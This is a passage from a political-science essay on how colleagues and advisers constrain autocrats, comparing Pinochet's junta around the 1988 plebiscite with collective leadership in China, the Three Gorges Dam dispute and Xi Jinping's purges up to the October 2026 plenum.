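The No vote won by 54.7 percent to 43 percent, a margin of more than 800,000 votes. The next evening Pinochet went on television in uniform, after a month in civilian clothes, and said that voters had decided only on a person and had left the constitution untouched, as Barros describes in the chapter *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*. The electoral court's ruling, *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, 2020), records that the court then checked the final tables region by region before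 reporting to Pinochet. He served the extra year the constitution allowed and handed over the presidency in March 1990.

### Was Pinochet really constrained?

Jiménez calls Barros's account of the Comptroller valuable but too favourable. Barros writes that the office supervised the government without interruption and sent back thousands of decrees every year. He notes that Pinochet never issued a "decree of insistence", which would have let him override the Comptroller if all his ministers signed it. The events of 1978 suggest that Pinochet had no need to override a Comptroller he could replace. Fernández went back to the cabinet within four months. His successor, Osvaldo Iturriaga, was a reserved official close to the government. He avoided public quarrels with it and kept the job for 19 years.

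The number of returned decrees is also poor evidence of resistance. In 1977 the office received 163,277 acts and sent back almost 9 percent, mostly in the normal course of business. Newspapers cited this figure to make Humeres's ruling on the consultation look routine.

Jiménez also thinks that Barros overlooks how closely the office and the regime worked together at first. The office's lawyers drafted laws for the junta and advised its ministries. One of them, Mónica Madariaga, later admitted that she had wanted a coup while Allende was in power and had used her post as a barricade for her political views. After the coup Humeres lent her to the new government, and she became Pinochet's legal adviser. Although she had trained in the office that was supposed to referee between the commanders, she helped Pinochet defeat a proposal to rotate the junta's leadership and rise above the others.

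Scholars who regard the regime as one-man rule can also point out that Pinochet removed Leigh and won the 1988 nomination although his colleagues wanted someone else. They read the 1980 constitution as a way to keep him in power. The minutes Barros used cannot fully refute this view, because they would not record a threat made in a corridor. But these scholars have difficulty explaining the night of the plebiscite. If Pinochet had held unlimited power, he would not have needed the other commanders' signatures, and their refusal would not have stopped him.

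On balance, the evidence supports a narrower version of Barros's argument. The other commanders could restrain Pinochet in matters that required their consent or their forces. They had much less influence over appointments that he could make alone, including that of the comptroller general.

### Why 1988 turned out differently

Each commander had his own troops in both 1978 and 1988, so separate command of force does not by itself explain the difference. The people who had to act had changed. To hold the 1978 consultation, Pinochet needed a decree, a cooperative Comptroller and ordinary officials to run the polling stations. His opponents on the junta could have stopped him only by threatening force, and they would have had to do it within a week. In October 1988 he needed the armed forces to seize the capital and the police to open the streets, so his colleagues could stop him by doing nothing.

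The formal rules had changed in the same direction. Pinochet had called the 1978 consultation on his own initiative, and no rule settled what would follow if he lost. The 1980 constitution required the plebiscite and set its timing and the consequences of a No vote. Anyone who wanted to avoid those consequences now had to break rules that all four services had accepted.

The facts were also harder to suppress in 1988 than in 1978. The 1978 dispute was over the law, and only the Comptroller had the authority to decide it, so his objection lost its force once he was replaced. In 1988 thousands of opposition volunteers had the vote totals, and hundreds of foreign observers were in the country. Pinochet could not have changed those totals by dismissing one official. Matthei's statement was useful because others could confirm it by morning. It also showed the other commanders that at least one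 of them would not join a coup. They needed to know this because, before the vote, Matthei had discussed the danger with Stange only in general terms and had not spoken to Merino.

Finally, the commanders had their own reasons to accept the result. In January 1978, a commander who sided with Humeres risked appearing allied with the foreign governments that had just condemned Chile. Ten years later, a No vote would keep Pinochet and the junta in office for one more year. It would deny Pinochet another eight-year term, but the heads of the navy, air force and police had not wanted him as the candidate. Emergency powers would have raised him further above them and made them share the blame for any bloodshed.

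Officers' views of an honest count depended on their interests. In May 1988 the CIA reported that some in the army had concluded that the No side must not win. They feared a civilian government would help Washington investigate the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister, and other military abuses. If the other commanders had expected prosecution, they might have found Fernández's arithmetic more convincing.

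Foreign pressure is a rival explanation for their conduct. In the days before the vote, American officials warned the junta, the army and Pinochet not to cancel it, and asked Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain to do the same privately. The men who later refused to sign were among those warned, so it is impossible to tell how they would have acted without the warnings. The pressure probably made refusal easier, but it still depended on commanders who were able to refuse.

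Humeres and the two courts also differed from most advisers to autocrats because they certified law and facts, and the government needed their approval before it could act or claim a valid result. The other commanders could see when an approval was missing or had been reversed. A private counsellor has no such power, and the ruler may be the only other person who knows what the counsellor advised. According to the American ambassador, Pinochet's closest advisers had realized by the end of September that he was likely to lose. No member of the junta is known to have protected their right to tell him so. Matthei, who did tell him, was the commander of the air force, not a private adviser.

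## Collective leadership and policy advisers in China, 1978 to 2012

Chile's commanders agreed on rules for sharing power while each led his own armed force. China had a single army, and its leaders wrote their rules after Mao's death in 1976, hoping to prevent another Mao. Many of them had lost their posts in the Cultural Revolution. By the end of 1978 the most powerful was Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice.

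### The rules and where the party wrote them

In February 1980, the Central Committee adopted the first of the new texts, the Chinese Communist Party's *关于党内政治生活的若干准则* (guiding principles for political life within the party). It required party committees at every level to decide major policies and appointments collectively. The secretary who headed a committee was to be the equal of its other members, and each member was to have defined duties.

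Several clauses dealt directly with advice. They forbade officials to tell leaders only what they wanted to hear or to report only good news. They also forbade anyone to order or induce a subordinate to lie. Leaders were not allowed to punish a member for a mistaken opinion or investigate a critic's motives, as Mao had done with Peng Dehuai.

Members lost this protection if they opposed the party's basic political position, leaked secrets or spread views contrary to party policy among the public. They could never contradict a decision of the central leadership in a newspaper or broadcast. An economist in the party could therefore tell a minister that a policy would fail but could not say so in a newspaper. Party committees and their discipline commissions checked compliance, so party leaders largely policed themselves.

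Deng explained the reasoning to an enlarged Politburo meeting that August in a speech, *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (Deng 1980). He said first secretaries often decided everything and committees seldom voted. He traced the decline of normal debate to two campaigns, one in 1958 against officials who had urged economic caution and another in 1959, the year of the Lushan conference. He blamed institutions more than individuals, arguing that bad institutions could push even good people in the wrong direction. He wanted each party secretary to have only one vote and no leading official to hold office indefinitely.

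Deng did not want institutions that could block the leadership, however. In 1986 he praised the existing system for allowing quick decisions and warned that too much emphasis on checks and balances might cause problems.

The party constitution of 1982 repeated the rule that committees decide major issues after discussion. By 2007 they also had to vote on such issues, according to China Daily's *Party Constitution (Part III)* (2007). If the two sides were nearly equal in number, the committee was to investigate further and vote again, except in an emergency. The same text combined collective leadership with a division of labour, the basis for giving each leader a separate portfolio such as the economy, propaganda or security.

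Other norms were mostly unwritten. Tung and Wu (2021), in *What Can Comparative Authoritarianism Tell Us About China Under Xi Jinping*, describe the general secretary as only "the first among equals" on the Politburo Standing Committee, although he was also state president and chairman of the Central Military Commission. By convention he served two five-year terms, and Standing Committee members retired at the first party congress after they turned 68.

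In June 2007 the party introduced an advisory vote on who should join the Politburo. It asked more than 400 senior officials, mostly full and alternate members of the Central Committee, to mark the people they thought suitable on a list of nearly 200 names. It held a similar vote in May 2012. The party published no totals, and the top leaders still settled the final list.

| Norm | Where it stood in writing |
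|---|---|
| Collective decisions by majority | 1980 principles; party constitution |
| One vote for the secretary | Deng's speech; the 1980 principles call him an equal member |
| Separate portfolios | 1980 principles; party constitution |
| No office for life | Deng's speech; 1982 party constitution, with no set number of terms |
| Two five-year terms | State constitution, but only for the presidency among the three top posts |
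| Retirement at 68 | No published rule |
| Informal votes on Politburo candidates | No published rule; official press reports afterwards |

### Economists and their patrons

Zhao Ziyang, premier from 1980 and general secretary from 1987, relied on a circle of young economists for ideas about reform. Chen Yizi, one of the most influential, directed the Institute for Economic Structural Reform under the State Council, China's cabinet. He had supported breaking up the rural communes and returning to family farming. An obituary, *Chen Yizi, a Top Adviser Forced to Flee China, Dies at 73*, quotes a friend who called him "a bridge to new ideas" and credited him with bringing new people into the system.

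Even a junior researcher could reach Zhao. In late 1987, Wang Jian, a 33-year-old assistant research fellow at the State Planning Commission, and others proposed that China's coastal regions should produce for export. They argued that this would relieve a shortage of raw materials and give work to surplus rural labour. Zhao adopted the idea, but Nathan (1988) points out in *Reform at the Crossroad* that Zhao still depended on Deng for the authority to carry it out.

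Chen Yun, whom Mao had blamed for economic caution in 1958, was the patron of a more conservative group. He accepted markets within limits set by the state plan, and compared the economy to a bird that needs room to fly but will escape without a cage. His allies Yao Yilin and Song Ping ran the State Planning Commission for much of the 1980s. Deng often had to accommodate Chen. In December 1980, Deng said that a speech by Chen would guide economic work for a long time (*Implement the Policy of Readjustment, Ensure Stability and Unity*, Deng 1980).

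The two camps overlapped. Wang Jian, for instance, worked for the planning commission when he took his proposal to Zhao. A separate commission for reforming the economic system tried for years to draft a programme that everyone could support, but failed. Disagreement among the leaders gave economists room to argue, since a proposal that one leader disliked might appeal to another.

Arguing about economic policy was fairly safe. In 1988 Deng pressed for a rapid end to price controls, while the economists Wu Jinglian and Liu Guoguang advised bringing inflation under control first. The Politburo approved Deng's plan in August, but panic buying followed and the leaders withdrew the plan within weeks. Consumer prices rose by almost 19 percent that year. The economists' advice had not changed the decision, but neither was punished for it. Zhao lost influence over the economy to Li Peng, who had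 succeeded him as premier, and to Yao Yilin.

In spring 1989 students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing and demanded political reform. Chen Yizi urged the leadership to talk to them. On 19 May his institute, two others and an association of young economists issued a statement calling for the leaders to reveal how they had reached their decisions, and for emergency meetings of the legislature and of a party congress. The 1980 principles had banned this kind of public dissent.

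Zhao lost his post because he sympathized with the students. Gewirtz's *What Would China Look Like Today Had Zhao Ziyang Survived* describes the party's later efforts to erase him from the history of reform. After soldiers cleared the square on 4 June, Chen fled abroad and became the most wanted senior party official, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dissident Chen Yizi, former aide to Zhao Ziyang, dies in Los Angeles* (2014). The authorities dissolved his institute and the government's rural research centre. One of the centre's economists, Bai Nansheng, spent nine months in jail. Chen later said that the student movement had "set back the reform process twenty years", according to Human Rights Watch's *10 Years After Tiananmen*.

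The institutes had taken a public stand in a leadership struggle, so their closure does not prove that unwelcome economic analysis was dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *What does the future hold for China's economic transformation* reports that a small government office studying how to replace planning with markets also closed, but that the economists who designed market reforms fared better than the advocates of political reform. In late 1991 Jiang Zemin, Zhao's successor, consulted a group of economists including Wu Jinglian, and the following year the party adopted a "socialist market economy" as its goal. Jiang still found Wu's expertise useful, but Chen's institute had lost the only leader committed to keeping it open.

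### The experts who would not sign

The dispute over the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze is a better test of how far advisers could go, because the dissenters contradicted a powerful ministry on technical questions. Supporters wanted the dam for flood control, electricity and shipping. Opponents thought it too expensive, expected silt to build up in the reservoir and objected to moving more than a million people. Li Rui persuaded Mao to delay the project in 1958, then lost his post after Lushan. He returned to office in 1979 and kept opposing the dam, as Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* recounts.

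In 1985 members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory assembly of notables, spent 38 days inspecting the area. They concluded that the dam would cost three times the official estimate and should not go ahead soon. In 1986 the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, left the dam out of the five-year plan for 1986 to 1990. The water ministry then invited 412 experts to do a new feasibility study, according to Xinhua's *Naysayers helped gorges project* (2006). They worked in fourteen groups on subjects such as flood control, sediment and cost. Li Rui complained that over 90 percent of those in charge, including the experts, already favoured the dam.

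Nine of the 412 experts, about 2 percent, did not sign their group's report, according to Three Gorges Probe's *A List of Specialists Whose Views on the Three Gorges Project Differ* (1994). Another of its lists, *A Directory of the Advisors and Experts in Each Experts' Group* (1994), names eleven, and perhaps a twelfth in a garbled entry. Three of them came from the 56-member economics group and three from the 32-member electric power group. Three Gorges Probe opposed the dam, so it had a reason to look for dissenters, but it names each person and usually gives the objection.

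More experts disagreed than the missing signatures suggest. Another thirteen voiced objections but signed anyway. One of them, Ma Shijun, had argued that the dam would do the environment more harm than good. Another, Wu Boshan, thought the state could not afford it. Four of the thirteen had a narrower objection. They wanted a reservoir no higher than 160 metres, while the final plan set it at 175.

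The dissenters could put their views on record. Lu Qinkan refused to sign the flood-control report, but his paper was attached to it. When the head of the economics group, You, made the case for the dam in a 1989 science journal article, *兴建三峡工程是必要的、经济的、可能的*, the editors printed extracts from the dissenting experts alongside it.

The opponents then looked for a wider audience. In February 1989 the journalist Dai Qing published *Yangtze! Yangtze!*, a collection of arguments against the dam. In March, 272 NPC delegates, about a tenth of the total, petitioned to postpone it until the next century. The congress secretariat left their petition out of the official proposals, but Yao Yilin, by now a vice-premier, announced that construction could not start for at least five years.

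This success ended with the crackdown in June. Police held Dai for ten months, and the government banned her book and ordered the publisher to destroy the remaining 30,000 copies. Her arrest came in a wave of detentions after the protests, so the dam may not have been the only reason. But two members of the group running the feasibility study also wrote to the planning commission, accusing the book of encouraging the unrest and naming two of the commission's researchers. The 1980 principles forbade turning a technical disagreement into a political crime in this way.

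### How the leadership heard the objections

Shi and Ji (1994) wrote *The Comeback of the Three Gorges Dam (1989–1993)* for a later edition of Dai's book. They clearly opposed the project but report arguments on both sides. By their account, the State Council reopened the question in July 1990 and gave opponents a third of the speaking time at its meeting. It appointed a committee to examine the feasibility report. Two members of the committee's construction group, including the group's convener, refused to sign its favourable conclusions.

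Early in 1991 Wang Zhen and Wang Renzhong, two veteran politicians who were not in charge of the project, met ten experts and announced that construction of the dam should begin in the second half of 1992. That December the head of the state environmental agency, Qu Geping, told journalists that many environmental experts were "firmly opposed", although he did not condemn the dam himself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rare Note of Dissent Voiced on China Dam* calls his remark a lone objection amid growing official support.

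The Standing Committee discussed the question in February 1992 with other senior figures present. Four of its six members expressed reservations. Song Ping said the model of silt build-up did not yet give reliable numbers. Qiao Shi feared that engineers were oversimplifying the resettlement and wanted opposing views voiced. Li Ruihuan asked about flood control, resettlement and silt, and said propaganda should not be one-sided. Yao Yilin had dropped his proposal for a five-year delay but still asked for flexibility. Yang Shangkun, the state president, added that the Academy of Military Sciences opposed starting under current conditions.

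The leaders therefore knew the main objections, unlike most of the Politburo members who approved the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They still let the project go ahead. Shi and Ji mention no vote, and the two officials who briefed the meeting both supported the dam. Jiang Zemin told everyone to end the debate but warned against putting political labels on opponents.

Qiao and Li Ruihuan had asked for a fair hearing but did not get one when the NPC met a month later. Officials gave each delegate a glossy volume in favour of the dam and each delegation a single set of opposing papers to share. One delegate distributed 500 copies of journal issues containing criticism, and another brought 200 copies of articles from Hong Kong. When Huang Shunxing, a delegate from Taiwan, tried to speak against the resolution, the chairman had the sound system turned off.

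Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam* reports that on 3 April 1992, 1,767 delegates voted for the Three Gorges Dam, 177 voted against, 664 abstained and 25 did not vote. (Shi and Ji give 644 abstentions, probably a misprint.) About a third of the delegates withheld their support, which was unprecedented in a legislature that normally approved whatever the party proposed.

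Part of the explanation is that Jiang did not give party members the usual instruction to vote yes. Also, many who abstained had no settled view of the dam. Qian Guoying, a delegate from Qinghai, said he had no choice but to abstain because he was poorly informed. The delegates won one change to the resolution, a sentence requiring further research into the problems experts had identified.

The experts who supported the dam later claimed success. Pan and Wang (2001), in *科学论证是重大工程正确决策的基础*, reported that construction was on schedule and within its approved budget. Pan Jiazheng, who headed the panel, told Xinhua in 2006 that critics had made the project better by forcing more thorough research. He put the total cost at about 180 billion yuan, 20 billion less than planned. But officials had raised their basic estimate, which excludes interest and later inflation, from 36 billion yuan in 1986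 to 75.1 billion in 1993, the year after the vote. Higher prices explain part of the increase, but delegates had voted without the later figure, and the builders kept to a budget approved after the NPC voted.

Lu Qinkan continued to object, and in 2000 he and 54 others published an appeal in a science journal, *三峡工程应认真贯彻先按156米运用和移民的初期方案* (Lu 2000). They pointed out that under the plan put to the NPC, the reservoir was to run at 156 metres first so that engineers could see how much silt collected near Chongqing, but the builders now meant to raise the water to 175 metres by 2009. The water reached 175 metres in 2010. In 2011 the State Council acknowledged urgent problems with resettlement, the environment and landslides around the reservoir.

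### Did the rules bind anyone?

Tung and Wu are among those who argue that Chinese politics became institutionalized, meaning that rules increasingly decided who held power and for how long. They credit Deng's arrangements with two decades of stability among the elite. Older research treated the same arrangements as a source of conflict, because ministries spent so much time bargaining with one another. Tung and Wu think the arrangements did more good than harm, and cite studies finding that authoritarian regimes with such institutions last longer and attract more investment.

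Two prominent sceptics are Joseph Fewsmith and Joseph Torigian. In *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), Fewsmith argues that leaders depended on allies in key posts and that apparent norms reflected a balance of power among them. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), Torigian argues that Deng defeated Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, through his prestige and his ties to the army and other veterans, without having to win a contest over policy in the party's formal bodies. Deng's August 1980 speech can support this reading, since in it he both condemned the concentration of power and announced that Hua would give up the premiership to Zhao.

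The sceptics are right about the 1980s. The Central Committee was supposed to choose the general secretary, but in January 1987 party elders helped force Hu Yaobang out of the post at an enlarged Politburo meeting. The 1982 party constitution required the chairman of the Central Military Commission to sit on the Standing Committee. When Deng wanted to leave the Standing Committee in 1987 but keep the military post, the party deleted the requirement. Its leaders also agreed privately to refer the most important questions to him.

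In May 1989 the Standing Committee could not agree on whether to impose martial law. Deng and other elders, none of whom had a seat on it, settled the question and chose Jiang to replace Zhao as general secretary. Zhao wrote in his memoirs that the Standing Committee had never formally voted. The rules had not protected Zhao, so they were unlikely to protect his advisers.

The evidence is more mixed for the years after the elders died in the 1990s. Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002, and Hu Jintao did the same ten years later. Nobody aged 68 or over stayed on the Politburo after the congresses of 2002, 2007 or 2012. But in 1997 the leaders had used an age limit of 70 to retire Qiao Shi, while Jiang stayed on at 71. They lowered the limit to 68 in 2002, when Li Ruihuan was 68. Jiang also kept the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission until 2004, and Tung and Wu acknowledge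 that his influence made it hard for Hu to discipline members of other factions.

An orderly retirement looks the same to outsiders whether the leader respects a rule or his colleagues are strong enough to make him go. Outsiders can tell the difference only when a ruler wants to break the rule and his colleagues have to decide whether to stop him, as happened under Xi Jinping after 2012.

### Safer critics without an institution of their own

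Advisers could benefit from a balance of power even if the rules did not bind the leaders. Tung and Wu cite research in which rulers with less concentrated power allow more media freedom to commit themselves to sharing power with other elites. Something similar may explain why Chinese critics of the dam could publish at all in the late 1980s, when the State Council was still undecided.

Critics were also safer than they had been under Mao. In 1991 Wang Zhen called Li Rui a counter-revolutionary, a label that could have sent Li to prison a generation earlier. Li replied, "Then arrest me", and nobody did. Lu was still publishing objections in an official journal more than ten years after he refused to sign. But some critics were safer than others. Li was a veteran revolutionary whom the leaders had known for decades. At the 1992 meeting, Bo Yibo, another elder, named him among four opponents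 who deserved an adequate explanation. By 1993 some less prominent critics had lost their seats on advisory bodies.

Advisers had patrons, and the better-placed ones also had some personal safety, but few had much independence. Zhao's institutes depended on Zhao. In the dam dispute, the water ministry organized the study and chose the experts, and officials decided how much of the opposing case delegates would see. Several Standing Committee members wanted the critics to be heard, but none is known to have given them an office, a budget or a guaranteed place on the agenda.

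## The end of collective leadership under Xi Jinping

When Xi Jinping became general secretary in November 2012, Hu Jintao also handed him the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission. Jiang Zemin had kept that post when Hu became general secretary, so Xi began with more formal authority than Hu had. Over the next decade Xi took control of decisions, appointments and coercive force from his colleagues, a process political scientists call personalization. The party constitution still requires collective leadership, but no group of insiders has visibly overruled him.

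### The norms he broke

The party had never prosecuted a current or former member of the Standing Committee for corruption, and this unwritten norm was the first to end. In 2014 the party announced an investigation of Zhou Yongkang, a former member who had overseen the police and courts until 2012, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison.

In October 2016 the Central Committee declared Xi the "core" of the leadership. Deng had used the word for Mao, himself and Jiang, but Hu never received the title. It did not change any voting rules, and the Committee stated at the same meeting that nobody could violate collective leadership for any reason. But colleagues who must uphold the general secretary as the core can hardly treat him as first among equals, and a member who votes against him risks being accused of disloyalty.

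Days after the October 2017 party congress, the new Politburo decided that each member would report in writing every year to the Central Committee and the general secretary. The rule made Xi the supervisor of colleagues who were supposed to be his equals, even within their own portfolios.

The party also dropped the informal votes on Politburo candidates that it had held in 2007 and 2012. Instead, Xi interviewed 57 current and retired leaders between April and June 2017, and other senior figures consulted about 290 more people, according to Xinhua's account that October. Xinhua said the votes had encouraged favours and bribery, and accused Zhou Yongkang, among others, of canvassing. That may be true, but several officials see the result of a ballot, whereas only the interviewers know which candidates were popular in private interviews.

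In March 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to delete the two-term limit on the presidency from the state constitution. In 1992, by contrast, about a third of the delegates had withheld their support from the Three Gorges Dam. The presidency carries little power of its own, but it was the only one of Xi's three posts with a written two-term limit.

Xi took a third term as general secretary in October 2022, aged 69, which broke both the two-term convention and the custom of retiring at 68. The age rule no longer determined who else stayed in the leadership. Li Keqiang, the premier, and Wang Yang, another Standing Committee member, left at 67, while General Zhang Youxia stayed on the Politburo at 72. Xi's allies filled the other six seats on the Standing Committee. Guoguang Wu (2025), in *The Dictator’s Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, expects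 Xi to begin a fourth term in late 2027 and sees no serious challenge to him.

Nobody is known to have tried to stop Xi from breaking these norms, which supports the view of Fewsmith and other sceptics that the norms reflected a balance of power. The norms may still have influenced Jiang and Hu, who never challenged them as much as Xi did.

### The purges and the plenum of October 2026

The removals continued after Xi chose loyal colleagues in 2022. Qin Gang lost his post as foreign minister in July 2023, after seven months in office. The removals went much further in the military leadership, where only two of the seven men the party appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remain.

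| Member appointed in 2022 | Role | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Investigation announced in January 2026; party expulsion in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Party expulsion in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Member, later defence minister | Lost his posts in October 2023; party expulsion in June 2024 |
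| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Investigation announced in January 2026; party expulsion in September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspension in November 2024; party expulsion in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Became vice-chairman in October 2025 and joined the Politburo in October 2026 |

Each round was larger or reached higher than the one before. The party expelled Li and his predecessor as defence minister, citing a lack of loyalty, according to JURIST's *China Communist Party expels two former defense ministers from party* (2024). The next year it expelled He Weidong, then the second-highest-ranking general, and eight other senior figures, according to Moritsugu's *China expels general and 8 other senior officials from Communist Party* (2025). The most surprising case was Zhang Youxia, a friend of Xi's family and one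 of the few senior Chinese officers with combat experience. *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, from the American research institute CSIS, counts more than 100 senior officers below the commission who have lost their posts or disappeared from view since 2022.

Civilians also lost their positions. Ma Xingrui, a former rocket scientist who had run the Xinjiang region, was the third of the Politburo's 24 members to be removed, after the two generals (CTV News' *China expels Politburo member Ma Xingrui in anti-corruption campaign*).

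The Central Committee confirmed the latest expulsions at its Fifth Plenum, a full meeting held from 26 to 29 October 2026. The communiqué, published by the state news agency Xinhua, lists 162 full members and 117 non-voting alternates as attending, compared with the 205 and 171 elected at the 2022 party congress. Of the 43 full members missing, 24 had left empty seats and nearly 20 more were absent, although only three of those were formally under investigation, according to IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Diplomat. A year earlier, 168 full members had attended, according to Egmont Institute's *The (In)Auspicious Number Four*. The newsletter writer Bill Bishop found no lower turnout since 1968 among plenums with published figures.

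The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, a record (Hürriyet Daily News, *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled*, 2026). *The Fifth Plenum* (Hu, 2026), an article in a magazine that campaigns for religious liberty, puts the split at 17 civilians and 16 officers. Since 2022 the party has removed 37 full members of the Central Committee, 18 percent of those elected, and 15 alternates.

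In these cases the Politburo approved expulsions, and the Central Committee, which formally elects the Politburo, ratified them afterwards. If Xi's colleagues tried to appeal from the Politburo to the Central Committee, as Khrushchev did in the Soviet Union in 1957, they would find it harder than he did, because the committee's members have seen almost a fifth of their number disappear.

The plenum promoted ten alternates to full membership and Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but appointed nobody new to the military commission. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that Zhang is the commission's only member besides Xi. IANS reports three filled posts besides Xi's, but the same article calls Zhang the sole remaining vice-chairman, and CSIS also counts only him.

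Observers disagree about why the seats are empty. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Hung Yao-nan, a scholar at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told a panel on the plenum that Xi has enough candidates but is deliberately leaving the posts vacant to replace collective decision-making with his own. The Diplomat argues that Xi has too few full generals to choose from and cannot risk promoting another who turns out to be corrupt. It expects him to rebuild the commission at the 2027 congress. If he does, Hung's explanation will look weaker, though the new members would still owe their seats to Xi.

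The Central Military Commission was never as collective as the Politburo Standing Committee, because China's constitution gives its chairman overall responsibility for its work. But when the chairman had six colleagues on the commission, several officers could hear the same briefing and notice if a colleague's warning disappeared. Zhang Shengmin, whose career has been in political work and discipline, is now the only other member.

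### Why nobody stopped him

Newser's *Xi Is Purging Communist Party Officials at a Rapid Pace* quotes Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who thinks the purges have sped up because Xi faces little resistance at the top. This does not explain why people with so much to lose did not resist.

In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), the political scientist Victor Shih traces the weakness of Xi's colleagues back to Mao. He argues that Mao spent his last years replacing experienced, well-connected officials with people who could not threaten him. Some had a political stain on their records that Mao could use against them at any time, and others were newcomers with few allies. Mao's chosen successors lost power soon after his death, but the veterans who replaced them followed a looser version of the same strategy, each preferring juniors who posed no danger to him. Shih concludes that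 this produced two generations of weak leaders, so that when Xi took office in 2012, few colleagues had the connections to resist him.

This would explain why Xi consolidated power much faster than Deng, who had to bargain with Chen Yun and other veterans. In Boix and Svolik's model, each ally brought little power of his own, so a challenger would have needed the support of almost all of them. But Hu Jintao worked with colleagues of the same generations and never dominated them. Shih's theory can account for this if Hu was as weak as his colleagues and still had to contend with Jiang's network, in which case the decisive difference in 2012 was Xi himself. Some of Xi's early victims were also powerful. Zhou Yongkang had followers in the police and the oil industry, and two retired generals, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, had promoted much of the army's command.

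Xi removed such people with two instruments that a general secretary does not automatically control. One was the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's internal investigator, which can hold officials for months without a lawyer. Corruption was common enough under Jiang and Hu that its inspectors could build a case against a great many officials, including any who opposed Xi. By the party's count, discipline bodies have punished 7.9 million people since 2012. According to Newser, they disciplined almost 890,000 in 2024, 46 percent more than the year before.

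The other instrument was the army. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* records that in his first five years Xi purged Guo and Xu, both former vice-chairmen of the military commission, and two of its serving members. After that, an insider who wanted to threaten Xi with removal had no obvious general to turn to for support. Brezhnev's colleagues faced a similar problem in 1979, but two other Politburo members controlled the Soviet army and secret police, whereas Xi keeps close control of both himself.

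Xi also never attacked everyone at once. When Li Shangfu fell in 2023, five men besides Xi were left on the military commission, and each could reasonably hope to be spared if he stayed loyal, though four were not spared. Opposing Xi alone would have been more dangerous than waiting, and opposing him together would have required talking first, which could itself be treated as plotting. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists forming "self-serving cliques" among the two generals' offences, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, had already noticed the accusation of faction-building behind the first announcement in January. At Lushan, Mao's supporters had likewise treated private talks among critics as proof of a plot.

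As at Lushan, nobody can tell how many of the silent insiders wanted to resist. Some may have welcomed a stronger leader in 2012. In *Overreach* (2022), the political scientist Susan Shirk argues that collective leadership under Hu had let the military, security and propaganda bureaucracies pursue their own interests with little restraint. Bo Xilai, a Politburo member who had hoped to join the Standing Committee, had also just fallen in a scandal over his wife's murder of a British businessman. Colleagues who gave Xi more authority to deal with such problems may not have expected him to use it against them.

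### Are the purges a sign of weakness, or just about corruption?

Xi keeps purging his own appointees even though he has no rivals. The Week's *Empty seats in the Great Hall* (2026) quotes the Singapore columnist Han Yong Hong, who thinks that Xi, despite his power, has "still struggled to secure genuine loyalty" from the bureaucracy. Earlier in 2026 Xi complained of "performative obedience" and of flatterers ready to desert. This is Wintrobe's dilemma from the ruler's side, and each new round of punishments makes it worse. An article in China Leadership Monitor describes a strongman's insecurity as incurable, however many people he purges.

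Xi may well be insecure, but this does not mean that other insiders can restrain him. In Boix and Svolik's model, a weak ruler shares power because he has no choice. Xi, by contrast, left seats empty, gave his colleagues no visible new powers and scheduled more supervision for officials below them. He may fear conspiracies that do not exist, or the purges may have broken up a real one before it became dangerous. Successful plots look much like ordinary politics until the plotters act, and Khrushchev was on holiday by the Black Sea when his colleagues moved to remove him.

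The party's explanation is corruption. Xinhua reports that investigators found Zhang and Liu had taken huge bribes in return for promotions. This is plausible. In Semafor's *Xi steps up corruption purge* (2026), its China columnist says that graft has become more pervasive despite the anti-corruption campaign and has moved into the technology industries where Xi directs state money. China Leadership Monitor suggests that some of Xi's appointees, such as Miao Hua, stole more recklessly because they thought loyalty to him made them untouchable. It adds that the party has suppressed the press, civil society and independent courts that help other countries control corruption.

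In 2016, the Christian Science Monitor's *For China's Xi, anticorruption drive is all about Communist Party survival* reported that critics saw Xi's anticorruption campaign as a way to push aside rivals, while others took seriously the claim that corruption could destroy the party. The two explanations are compatible, because if many officials take bribes, the choice of whom to investigate can be political even when every charge is true.

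A third possibility is more relevant to advice. TRT World's *Inside Xi’s purge of China’s top generals and the battle for control* (2026) lists disagreements over military modernization and the timetable for Taiwan among the explanations for Zhang's fall. If Zhang had told Xi that the army would not be ready to take Taiwan in time, his case would closely resemble Peng Dehuai's. But no published evidence shows that he did, and the official charges do not mention such a dispute.

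Whatever the motive for the purges, the officers who remain have good reason to be careful about what they report. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* warns that Xi may end up surrounded by sycophants and misjudge what his forces can do. This is a forecast, but it fits Weeks's finding about personalist rulers and war.

### What happened to the economists

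In the 1980s and 1990s an economist could disagree with Deng about prices and keep his job. Under Xi the limits on such disagreement have tightened, although most of the evidence for this comes from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

Zhu Hengpeng was deputy director of the Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body that advises the leadership. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained him that spring after he allegedly criticized Xi's management of the economy in a private WeChat group. His comments reportedly included a veiled reference to Xi's mortality. The institute's director and party secretary also lost their posts.

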